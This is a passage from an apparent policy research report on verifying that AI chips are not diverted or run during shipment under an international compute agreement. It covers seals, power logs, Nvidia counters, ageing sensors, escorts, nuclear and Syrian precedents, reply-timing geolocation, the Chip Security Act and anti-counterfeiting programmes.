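| Threshold in the MIRI draft | Servers needed in 45 hours | Servers needed in 30 days | Power for the 30-day case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations (approval required) | 8 | 1 | 10 kW |
| 10^23 operations (limit for older models) | 78 | 5 | 51 kW |
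| 10^24 operations (limit for new models) | 772 | 49 | 500 kW |

Half a megawatt is plausible for a large warehouse, and 10 kilowatts is about what an electric shower uses. Tracking location is almost no help here, because the crates are where they should be. The warehouse doesn't have to reach a threshold by itself either. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so a host could use stored chips to speed up a run elsewhere.

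The inspector can respond by controlling the storage hall's electricity. The hall needs power only for lights, cameras and a few other devices, so a small circuit breaker and a sealed meter on its supply would make even one running server obvious. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a chip's power use difficult to falsify without physical modifications, and the same should be true of a hall's. The meter would miss power from a second cable or a generator, so those would have to be visible on the cameras.

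### Blocked sockets and missing parts

An inspector could also make the servers harder to run by putting sealed caps over their power and network sockets. An intact cap shows that nobody used that socket, but someone could still have powered the server by opening the case and supplying the boards directly. Caps on the network sockets would keep a server out of a larger cluster but wouldn't stop it from running alone. A DGX H100 has six power inlets, so the shipment would need 7,500 caps for power alone. Since a sealed crate already covers the sockets, caps are useful mainly as a second layer for crates that someone may have to open on the way, such as at customs.

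Removing a part and shipping it separately works only if the host can't easily replace it. Power supplies are easy to remove, but the host could easily buy more. The baseboards that each connect eight H100 modules are a better choice, since the modules can't run without one. However, a state that owns 10,000 H100s probably has other H100 servers whose baseboards it could use, so the method would stop a thief more reliably than a state. Separating modules from baseboards also risks damage and leaves the inspector two shipments to track.

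The missing part could be digital instead. Petrie and Aarne discuss encrypting firmware or tuned settings that a chip can't operate without. An inspector could then withhold the decryption key until the chip arrives. They object that an attacker who obtained one working copy of the firmware could use it on every chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

An operating licence avoids that problem if each chip needs its own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a security processor block an AI chip unless it has installed a recent firmware update, for example one from the last three months. A three-month licence would last the whole journey, but the period is adjustable, so the inspector could have the licences expire at departure and issue new ones on arrival.

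Requiring a valid licence for the chip to run would prevent operation instead of only revealing it. The chip would need a trustworthy clock to know that its licence had expired, and protection against someone reinstalling older firmware. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might add licences to existing chips if the manufacturer helped. They caution that physical attacks can make some devices accept unauthorised firmware, so a licence on an existing H100 would be weak protection against a state with thirty days of access.

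### A log of every time the power came on

The licence is one function of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a larger proposal with two main parts. A "guarantee processor" observes what the AI chip does and can sign statements about it, and a secure enclosure protects both the chip and the processor from tampering. Ideally the design would be open, so that states that don't trust each other could examine it.

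In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each device should log when it is switched on and off. The owner would have to explain the periods when it was off, since someone could have tampered with it then. During a shipment, by contrast, everyone expects the chips to be off for 33 days, and the host has to explain any period when they were on.

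The log would work as follows:

1. At departure, the inspector reads the log, records its last entry and switches the server off.
2. If anyone restores the power, the guarantee processor starts first and writes an entry with the time before it lets the AI chip run.
3. It writes another entry when the power goes off, or saves the time every few minutes in case the power fails suddenly.
4. On arrival, the inspector sends a random number, and the guarantee processor returns it in a signed copy of the log.
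5. The inspector checks the signature and looks for entries between the two tests.

An empty log is good evidence that the AI chip was not operated only if nobody could have run the chip without the guarantee processor, erased an entry or restored an old copy of the memory. The enclosure has to rule these out. Petrie and Aarne say that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verifying past use, and that an enclosure that disables the chip is needed only for guarantees about future use. Premise 4 is entirely about past use, so by their account a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for it.

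The log doesn't need a battery, because any use of the chip supplies the power to record it. But without a battery the clock stops, so the entries would show how long each period of use lasted, not when it happened. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a battery to keep an enclosure's active sensors working when the external power is off. That battery would have to last at least 33 days.

They judge that nation states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters a lot because a host would have to defeat the protection on 49 servers without leaving a trace to hide a training run of 10^24 operations in the warehouse. It would have to do so on only one server to hide that server's use.

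FlexHEG is also still a proposal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace chips without them in frontier AI development. Retrofitting would be quicker, and Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version in under two years. Neither would meet the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline.

### The counters that chips already have

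A counter that can only increase is simpler than a log. Suppose that it rises by one each time the chip starts. The inspector reads *C₁* during the last test at departure and *C₂* during the first test on arrival:

*unexplained starts = C₂ − C₁ − 1*

The 1 in the start count is the inspector's own start of the chip on arrival. Counting starts needs no clock or battery, but one unexplained start could mean ten seconds of operation at a customs post or a month of training. A second counter that records operating time would distinguish the two.

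Nvidia's chips already have something close to the second counter. The *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026), Nvidia's manual for its chip-monitoring software, lists a value called "timeRun", the total number of seconds for which a chip has had its driver loaded. Nvidia added the command for reading this value between versions 590 and 595 of the software, according to its *Change Log*, so an inspector needs a recent version and should confirm at enrolment that the command works on the chips. The value belongs to a "blackbox" record, which Nvidia's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_last_bbx_flush_time* describes as part of the InfoROM, a small memory on the board.

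If a chip ran for thirty days in the warehouse with its normal driver, the total on its counter would rise by about 2.6 million seconds. Without unauthorized use, it would rise only by the time spent on tests. The inspector has to switch on every chip to check its identity anyway, so reading the counter would take almost no extra time.

Still, the counter is an imperfect measure of operation, because an idle chip with its driver loaded adds as many seconds as a busy one, and a chip running under a modified driver might add none. The chip writes its blackbox record at intervals, so very short runs may not appear. The bigger weakness is that the host has physical control of the board. A state could probably reset or rewrite the number, since a counter meant for maintenance doesn't need the protection that a treaty would require.

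An unchanged total is therefore weak evidence that the chip was not operated, but an unexplained increase is strong evidence that it was. Other records are less helpful. Nvidia's software reports how much energy a chip has used, but only since the driver last loaded. Storage drives usually count the hours they have run, but the host will probably have removed the drives before the journey.

### Wear as evidence of use

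Use also changes a chip physically. Voltage and heat gradually make its transistors switch more slowly, and a ring oscillator can measure the change. It is a loop containing an odd number of inverters, circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and vice versa. With an odd number the loop can never settle, so its output keeps switching at a frequency of

*f = 1 / (2Nt)*

where *N* is the number of inverters and *t* is the delay in each. As the transistors age, *t* grows and *f* falls, as *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025) explains. Engineers use these sensors to monitor reliability and to detect recycled chips, which counterfeiters take from old equipment and sell as new.

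According to *Schmitt-Trigger-based Recycling Sensor and Robust and High-Quality PUFs for Counterfeit IC Detection* (2015), a sensor with a single oscillator can't reveal even one day of use, because chips differ so much when they leave the factory. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) describes one solution, which is to build two oscillators into the same chip, one that runs all the time and one that hardly ever runs. Both have nearly the same manufacturing history and temperature, so a growing gap between their frequencies is a sign of use.

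Calibrating each sensor against itself also helps. *Schmitt-Trigger-based Recycling Sensor and Robust and High-Quality PUFs for Counterfeit IC Detection* reports that a calibrated oscillator reliably detects one day of use, and detects 15 minutes of use with an error rate below 5 per cent. The paper's most sensitive proposed design detects a tenth of a second of use with an error rate below 1 per cent. *Silicon Dating* (2020) gives a more cautious figure for ring-oscillator systems, over 99 per cent accuracy within a month of moderate use, but says purpose-built circuits can detect a few days of use with high confidence.

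The right sensor would therefore probably detect a few days' use on a new chip, but chips with such sensors are hard to find. In 2020, *Silicon Dating* reported no known systems that included ageing sensors.

### Ageing in ordinary memory

For H100s, inspectors would have to find signs of ageing in the chips' existing circuits. Memory is a candidate, because the start-up values that make it useful as a fingerprint change slightly with age. In *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017), Gao, Ma and colleagues tested this on three microcontroller boards, reading 262,144 memory cells on each. They aged the boards in an oven at 80 °C and calculated that each hour there equalled about 11 hours of normal use at 25 °C.

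Randomly chosen cells were almost useless. Even before ageing, about 6 per cent of them changed between readings, and the equivalent of 22 days' use added only about one percentage point. Gao and colleagues therefore selected cells that were likely to be sensitive, by reading every cell nine times at room temperature and nine times hot and keeping those that consistently gave one value when cool and the opposite when hot. The last column of the table shows how many of these cells they needed to bring both the false-alarm and missed-detection rates below one in 10,000.

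| Time in the oven | Calculated equivalent in normal use | Extra cells that changed | Cells needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hours | 8.3 days | 3.3 percentage points | 4,764 |
| 48 hours | 22.1 days | 6.5 percentage points | 1,406 |
| 108 hours | 49.6 days | 8.6 percentage points | 840 |

The conversion from oven time to days of use is questionable. With the parameters Gao and colleagues published, their formula gives a factor of about 1.6 instead of 11, so 18 hours in the oven would represent little more than one day of normal use. The oven time itself may be the better guide, since a busy H100 runs much closer to 80 °C than to 25 °C. If so, the experiment suggests that less than a day of hard use can leave a detectable trace in a new microcontroller.

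That result probably doesn't apply to the example shipment. Van Aubel and colleagues found that, on older cards, Nvidia's drivers cleared start-up memory before anyone could read it. The ageing effect also builds up while a cell holds its start-up value, but a working AI chip constantly rewrites its memory.

The chips' age is a more basic problem. In the model that Gao and colleagues use, wear grows with the fourth root of time, so most of it happens early. For a chip that has already run for two years, the extra wear from another nine days is proportional to

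*739^0.25 − 730^0.25 ≈ 0.016*

For a new chip the figure is 9^0.25, or about 1.7. The same nine days would leave a trace about a hundred times weaker on the old chip. Some of the wear also fades once the power is off, so a chip that stayed off for the whole journey would still change a little, and a chip that ran only for the first few days would have time to partly recover.

Even weak sensors could reveal that the host had run many of the chips, because the inspector can combine their readings. If each sensor is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the sensors would flag about 4,000 chips in an unused shipment of 10,000 and about 6,000 if the host had run them all, a difference far too large to be chance. As with fingerprints, though, a warm testing room could shift every reading at once.

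The same approach is poor at detecting that only a few chips were run. In an unused shipment of 10,000 chips, a sensor that was right 99 per cent of the time would flag about 100, and normally between 80 and 120. If the host had run 24 of the chips, the sensor would flag about 124 on average, barely above that range. The inspector also couldn't tell which of the flagged chips had run.

### A single server for an afternoon

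Small-scale use is harder to rule out because one server needs no data centre, detour or unusual power supply. It can do useful work by running a finished model, which takes far less computing than training one. Generating one token, a fragment of a word, takes about two operations for each parameter that the model uses. If the model uses 100 billion parameters, a server working at a tenth of its training speed could generate about 4,000 tokens a second.

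Whether it matters that a chip was operated in transit depends on the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, a host that ran an existing model on one server for an afternoon would break the custody rules, but it could legally do the same with eight unmonitored chips elsewhere. An inspector could reasonably accept some uncertainty about whether such a run took place.

Proving that chips were not operated in transit matters more under an agreement that restricts how states use or modify particular models. Aarne and Petrie note that a host could break rules on deployment or fine-tuning with only a few compromised chips, and that removing a powerful model from a protected system might take just one. For such an agreement, crate seals and power logs on every server would be worth their cost, but tracking the convoy and adding up sensor readings would help very little.

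Copying a stored model is even harder to detect, because it doesn't require the AI chips. Someone could take the drive out of a server and read it on an ordinary computer, and every log, counter and ageing sensor on the chips would correctly show no use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which would take a little over five minutes to copy at 25 gigabits per second.

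Proving that the chips were not operated is therefore the wrong way to protect a stored model. If the host owns the model, it could have copied it before departure, and evidence about the journey cannot rule that out. If the model belongs to someone else, or must stay inside monitored facilities, the drives should not travel with the servers. Inspectors can watch the host remove the drives before the crates are closed, and the owner can send an encrypted copy of the model to the destination and release the key once the servers have passed their checks.

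## Escorts, trackers and secure transport

A host moving $310 million worth of chips would want guards on the road even if nobody were inspecting it. The guards take orders from the host and protect the cargo from thieves, and they can use force or call the police. They have done their job if the chips arrive. An inspector who rides along is there to report truthfully what happened to the cargo, but is unarmed and can't stop a robbery or a diversion.

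An agreement may need both guards and witnesses. If the host decides to divert a lorry, its guards will protect the diversion as they would a lawful journey. A witness without guards may only be able to report a theft, and the inspectorate would then struggle to tell whether the host had arranged it.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes chip company employees who watched a production run at the factory, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse. A witness who follows crates alone for days is an obvious target for a bribe, so witnesses should travel in pairs.

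### How states move nuclear material

Nuclear transport has the most developed rules for guards. Combining the IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection with American practice, a shipment goes roughly like this:

1. Planners choose a route that avoids unrest and natural hazards, keep the journey short, and vary dates and roads so that nobody can predict them. For spent fuel, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also makes the shipper identify safe stopping places in advance.
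2. The state vets everyone involved and tells as few people as possible when the shipment will leave.
3. Under a two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the material.
4. The crew searches the vehicle, loads it and locks it. American nuclear weapons travel with the Office of Secure Transportation, part of the Department of Energy. Its trailers resist impact and fire and have built-in obstacles to removing the cargo, and armed federal agents drive the armoured tractors and the escort vehicles.
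5. A control centre follows the journey. Escorts of spent fuel call in at random intervals of no more than two hours.
6. At a stop, an armed escort keeps the vehicle in sight and reports at least every 30 minutes.
7. The two sites agree beforehand where responsibility passes from one to the other. On arrival, the receiver checks the packages, locks and seals and notifies the sender.

These measures are meant to stop outsiders or a disloyal employee, not a diversion that the state itself has ordered. The IAEA separates the two tasks, with each state responsible for security and the agency responsible for safeguards.

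An inspectorate could still adapt several steps easily. One of the two people beside an open container could be an inspector, and the convoy could send the inspectorate copies of its reports. Armour adds nothing to the inspector's evidence. Secrecy is harder to reconcile with inspection, because nuclear planners keep shipment dates secret while the MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice. The host could give the inspectorate a window of several days and tell only the assigned inspectors the exact hour.

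Escorts can also misbehave even when the rules are good. In 2010 the Energy Department's inspector general reported 16 alcohol-related incidents in three years among Office of Secure Transportation personnel. Two happened during missions, while the convoys were parked overnight in secure places.

### Syria's chemical weapons

The removal of Syria's chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014 is the best example of a state transporting its own prohibited items under international supervision. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, and under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, roughly six times the weight of the example shipment. Destroying most of this safely during a civil war was impractical, so the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)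 formed a joint mission to supervise its removal by sea.

Syria packed the chemicals and drove them to the port of Latakia under its own guard, partly in armoured lorries from Russia. The United States supplied containers and satellite locators, and China supplied surveillance cameras and ambulances. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected the containers, with an escort that included Russian and Chinese warships. An American ship, the Cape Ray, later neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea.

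On land, the party under inspection both transported and guarded the stocks. The inspectors got most of their direct evidence at the two ends of the journey. By late October 2013 they had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites, and the OPCW said that all the declared stocks were under seal. A spokesman called the seals impossible to break, which is hard to reconcile with Johnston's results. At Latakia, inspectors checked the arriving cargo before it was loaded onto ships.

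The other two sites were too dangerous to visit. The inspectors had Syrian staff use sealed cameras to film specified parts of one site, near Aleppo. They then authenticated the time and location of the images, which showed an abandoned and badly damaged building. This worked because it is much easier to show on film that a building is a ruin than that a crate contains the right eight chips.

Under the timetable, the most dangerous chemicals should have left by the end of 2013 and nearly everything else by 5 February 2014, but the first load did not leave Latakia until 7 January 2014 and the last until 23 June. Syria blamed the fighting, reported two attempted attacks on convoys, and asked for more protective equipment. The United States called the requests unjustified and accused Syria of stalling. For weeks, fighting also cut off the last site, which held about 8 per cent of the stock.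 A locator on a container that had not left could not show whether a given road was really impassable, though a witness on the spot might have helped to settle it.

The removal also covered only what Syria had declared. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. For chips, the equivalent of undeclared chemical weapons would be hardware that never entered the register. The case is weak evidence about how well locators and seals resist cheating, because Syria was under heavy pressure, including from its ally Russia, to give up its declared stock. A host that wants to keep its declared chips would put locators and seals to a much harder test.

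### Trackers in chip shipments

US authorities have secretly placed trackers in some AI chip shipments at high risk of diversion to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). In one 2024 case, Reuters reported, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers.

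A tracker reports its own location, and the inspector infers the location of the cargo. The inference fails if someone leaves the tracker in the warehouse and drives the servers away, or empties the crate and lets the tracker complete the journey with it. Reuters quoted a US court document in which one smuggling suspect told another to look carefully for trackers. Putting the tracker inside the server makes it harder to find, but the server's metal case and the steel container weaken its signal.

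Under an agreement, inspectors would tell the host about the trackers, since a host that found a hidden radio in its servers would reasonably suspect that they had planted other devices. A tracker could be part of the electronic seal on each container, so that anyone who removed it would also have to defeat the seal. It would then be good evidence that the container kept to its route, but little evidence that the cargo stayed inside, because someone could cut through the back wall and remove crates without disturbing the seal.

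### Timing a chip's replies

The other way to locate a chip is to have it report its own location. Nvidia introduced an optional service for this, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which is less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no start date or list of covered chip models.

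The software runs on the server and streams data about the chips to a cloud service. For NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations only, it also collects signed reports, daily or on request, to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration has not been tampered with. The H100s in the example shipment would appear in the inventory without these reports.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence also uses communication delays to assess where chips are. In general, such a check works as follows:

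1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time, *t*, between sending and receiving.
4. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways. If *p* is the shortest time in which the chip could have signed, both times are in milliseconds, and *d* is the distance in kilometres, then *d ≤ 100 × (t − p)*.
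5. Other servers repeat the test, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

A host can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but it can't make the signal travel faster than light. This is the method's main advantage over satellite positioning, where a host may be able to fake the location. Satellite positioning also fails inside data centres, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that the network of servers would cost less than $1 million to set up.

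In October 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough comparison of tracking methods so far. CSET assessed whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation based on reply timing met all four criteria.

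CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than reply timing. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads, and says that timing has serious limitations. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so a chip could move undetected to an undeclared building across town. Timing also can't show who is using a chip. Tee and Happel warn that it depends on a stored key, which someone with physical access may be able to extract.

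CSET's ranking depends on the goal of enforcement. Feldgoise says export controls aim to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, because preventing all smuggling is impossible. Chips found per dollar is a sensible measure for that goal. But an inspector who must show that none of the 10,000 chips in a shipment is missing needs to be closer to certain, and the cheapest source of leads may not make that possible.

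### A crate cannot reply

The more basic limitation for a shipment is that a chip has to be running to respond, as with any attestation. A crated H100 can't respond, whether it is in the right warehouse or in another country. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that the method offers limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. This limitation applies to all 33 days of the example shipment.

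*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. Location checks based on reply timing would reveal nothing about these chips while they stayed in their boxes. Even once the chips were running, an accuracy of 20 miles might not show whether they were in Hong Kong or just over the border in Shenzhen.

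A missing reply is informative once the journey should be over. If the chips are due to start work on day 34, one that doesn't reply on day 35 needs an explanation. A reply during the journey would be even more informative, because it would prove that someone had switched the chip on. But a careful host would keep the chip off the network, so a missing reply during the journey doesn't prove that the chip stayed off.

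Avellar suggests layering the methods, with timing as a routine check and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and AI can now generate a convincing feed. Avellar also thinks that using these methods for export controls would be a good way to test them for a future agreement between states. That seems right for chips in data centres, but the methods would remain largely untested for chips moving between sites.

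### The Chip Security Act and its critics

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some of this compulsory for advanced American chips abroad. It is not yet law, but Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed it, along with other chip bills, on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, quoting Politico). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three of these bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

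Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips abroad within a year of enactment. Commerce could choose from options that include timing a chip's replies and periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a host could hide problems before each one. The audits also would not cover the journey, since they take place at the approved destination.

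Industry has raised several objections:

- **Security.** In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which hackers could exploit (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group, replies that the text rules out any reading that requires a kill switch, and that timing software could report a location without being able to stop the chip.
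- **Feasibility.** The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, though never in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). CAIS Action Fund adds that prototypes already run on H100s.
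- **Isolated sites.** Some data centres have no outside connection, so their chips can't answer a distant server. The bill would let them use audits or certification instead.
- **Trade.** Industry groups fear that tracking will make American chips less competitive. Supporters reply that the alternative is to block sales to whole regions. A sales executive at one Nvidia reseller worried that new US export rules could slow sales to vetted customers, but said that the reseller would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped to get sales approved (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

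The feasibility objection looks weak for running chips now that Nvidia is about to require customers to use its own tool. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a better objection, that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that imperfect checks still help regulators decide where to look. The context problem is smaller for custody, because an inspector mainly wants to know where the chip is.

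### Lorries, escorts and days

The example shipment fills 14 containers and needs 14 lorries, each carrying about 15 tonnes of cargo worth $22 million. The constraint is volume, since nine lorries carrying 25 tonnes each could handle the total weight of 213 tonnes. Metal crates, at an extra 100 kg each, would raise the load to about 24 tonnes per container, close to the weight limit.

Suppose the lorries travel in two groups of seven. Each group has a guard car at the front and another at the back, each carrying two guards, and a car carrying two inspectors. Two shifts of guards and inspectors alternate every 12 hours. A single driver can drive for 27 hours over three days, enough to cover about 1,900 km at 70 km/h. Under European rules, two drivers taking turns could cover the same distance in about 40 hours.

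| | One driver per lorry | Two drivers per lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries | 14 | 14 |
| Drivers | 14 | 28 |
| Guards | 16 | 16 |
| Inspectors | 8 | 8 |
| Time on the road | 72 hours | About 40 hours |
| Time parked | 45 hours | About 13 hours |
| Inspector-days, including a day to travel home | 32 | 24 |

Adding fourteen drivers is a cheap way to eliminate 32 hours of parking, when the cargo is easiest to reach. The seven lorries would stretch over more than 400 metres of motorway, too far for inspectors in one car to watch them all at once, so each lorry would also need a camera pointing at the doors of the one ahead.

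### Every transfer or a random share?

Moving a million chips in shipments of this size would take 100 journeys and 2,400 inspector-days. Spread over the MIRI draft's 120 days, that is 20 inspectors on the road at any time, which seems manageable. Moving chips from small clusters would require many more inspectors. If the same million chips travelled in single lorries carrying 160 chips each, they would need 6,250 journeys. With two inspectors spending two days on each journey, that would take 25,000 inspector-days, or more than 200 inspectors at a time, about three-quarters of the IAEA's total.

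The inspectorate could instead observe a random share of journeys. If it observes a fraction *q* of them and the host diverts *v* loads, the chance that inspectors are present for at least one diversion is about *1 − (1 − q)^v*.

| Share observed | Inspector-days | One load diverted | Five loads | Twenty loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,500 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 20% | 5,000 | 20% | 67% | 99% |
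| 50% | 12,500 | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 100% | 25,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that inspectors who are present always notice, and that the host can't tell in advance which journeys they will join. The inspectorate should therefore announce its choice only after the crew has sealed the container, so it will need to keep inspectors on standby near the departure sites.

Random observation works well against a host that diverts chips repeatedly but poorly against one that does it once. A single load of 160 chips could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in under eleven weeks, and a host might accept a 20 per cent risk of discovery to divert one. Seals and arrival checks therefore have to cover every load, with witnesses added on some.

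Witnesses add more when inspectors are less likely to notice defeated seals. In the earlier example of three crates missing from the shipment, crate seals alone gave an 87.5 per cent chance of detection if inspectors noticed half of all defeated seals. Witnesses on a random fifth of journeys would raise this only to 90 per cent. If inspectors noticed just one defeated seal in ten, the same witnesses would raise the chance from 27 to 42 per cent.

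## Recording each unit's history: lessons from electronics and medicines

Guards, witnesses and seals cover a single journey. The H100s in the example shipment left the factory years earlier, and some may have had several owners. An inspector has to rely mostly on records to learn where a chip has been since then.

Serialisation means giving every unit its own number, so a pharmacist can tell one box of tablets from another in the same batch. Traceability means keeping a history of who held each unit, where and when. Traceability depends on serialisation, because a history of "eight H100s" can't show which of the eight went missing.

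Recording a unit's history does not prove that an object matches its record. If a host moves a sticker from a real server to a dummy, an inspector who checks the dummy will see the real server's history. A long, consistent history can then do harm by making the inspector more confident that the dummy is real.

### Used parts sold as new

Buyers of military electronics have struggled with counterfeit parts for years. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) defines a counterfeit as a part that the original maker produced but whose quality is doubtful and which the seller presents as new. It may be a used part with new markings, a part that failed the maker's tests, or one that a factory made without permission. A clone is a copy made by someone else. Cloning an H100 would take one of the world's most advanced factories, so a chip inspector is far more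 likely to encounter counterfeits, such as a broken H100 presented as a working one.

Used parts enter the supply chain when recyclers strip them from discarded equipment, alter them and sell them on. Weapons stay in service for decades, often long after makers have stopped producing some of the parts, so military buyers may have to turn to brokers. Bernstein and colleagues describe a fighter-jet component that changed hands 15 times before installation, and conclude that global supply chains make chain of custody "unworkable". If each handover carried a 1 per cent chance of a recording error, 14 per cent of parts that changed hands 15 times would arrive with at least one error in their history, even if everyone were honest.

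The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked for quotes on parts through two internet platforms. It received replies from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China, and bought 16 military-grade parts. None was legitimate, according to GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012). Some vendors supplied parts for part numbers that don't belong to any real product, and they would presumably make up a part's history too.

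Laboratory tests caught these parts, but no single test was enough. In interim results from GAO (2011), three rare or obsolete parts each failed at least three of seven analyses. Each could therefore have passed as many as four, so a buyer who ran one of the seven at random might have accepted a fake more than half the time.

Nobody knows what share of the military's parts are fake, according to Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019), and sixteen deliberately risky purchases can't be used to estimate it. The best indication of scale comes from DARPA (2014), the US defence research agency, which linked more than a million suspect parts to known supply chain compromises over two years.

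### Approved sellers, paperwork and tests

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys parts for the US military, responded by restricting who may sell to it. DLA's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) lists the sources DLA trusted for microcircuits: original makers, their authorised distributors, and other suppliers it had vetted. Nearly all of them had to provide documents tracing each item. The exceptions were suppliers on a list approved for testing, who could sell parts without complete paperwork.

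SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the main standards for avoiding counterfeit electronic parts. AS5553 covers buyers, AS6081 covers independent distributors, and AS6171 describes tests for detecting counterfeits. These include examining the part's surface, X-raying it, opening its package and measuring its electrical performance. Opening the package destroys the part, so laboratories can do this only to a sample.

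An agreement on AI chips would need a similar exception for chips without paperwork. A state that declares smuggled H100s is unlikely to have genuine documents for them, and refusing to register them would encourage the state to keep them hidden. Inspectors could register such chips after a thorough examination and leave their earlier history blank.

The standards offer less protection against a state than against a counterfeiter. A counterfeiter gives up when passing the tests costs more than the part will sell for, but a state that wants a secret computing cluster may accept a loss on every chip.

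### SHIELD's one-cent chip

In 2014 DARPA launched a programme called SHIELD to give each part an identity that nobody could remove. It asked for a tiny chip, or "dielet", that would cost less than a cent and, in its programme manager's words, make counterfeiting "too expensive and technically difficult to do". In the announcement, DARPA promised 100 percent assurance against common threats.

The research institute SRI International built a version of the dielet that was a tenth of a millimetre square and 30 micrometres thick, small enough to fit inside another chip's package. It contained an encryption circuit and a unique 256-bit secret key. According to DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*, the design also included unpowered sensors to record attempts to remove or image the part, and the dielet was made fragile so that nobody could remove it intact.

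A check used a challenge and a reply, much like attestation, but the host chip didn't need to be switched on. The user held a reader against the part, radio waves from the reader powered the dielet, and a phone or tablet connected it to a secure server that checked the reply. Bernstein and colleagues put the exchange at one to two seconds. Serge Leef, who later managed the programme, said a dielet cost less than a cent while rival devices started at 25 cents, according to AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*. By then SHIELD had reached level 6 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning a prototype had worked in realistic conditions, but DARPA was still looking for organisations to adopt it. The programme has since ended, and DARPA's page on it lists no adopter.

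SHIELD therefore met its technical goals more clearly than its commercial ones, but the price of its dielets would hardly matter for AI chips. Dielets for all 10,000 chips in the example shipment, which is worth $310 million, would cost $100 at one cent each, or $2,500 at the rivals' price of 25 cents.

Custody would be a bigger problem. In SRI's plan, a chip maker sent its finished chips to a separate facility, which installed the dielets and sent the chips back or on to the customer. The chips therefore traveled to the facility without the dielets that were supposed to protect them. The dielet also sat in the package, not in the host chip's die, so someone might replace the die and leave the dielet undisturbed. A key held in a second processor has the same weakness.

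### Marking parts with plant DNA

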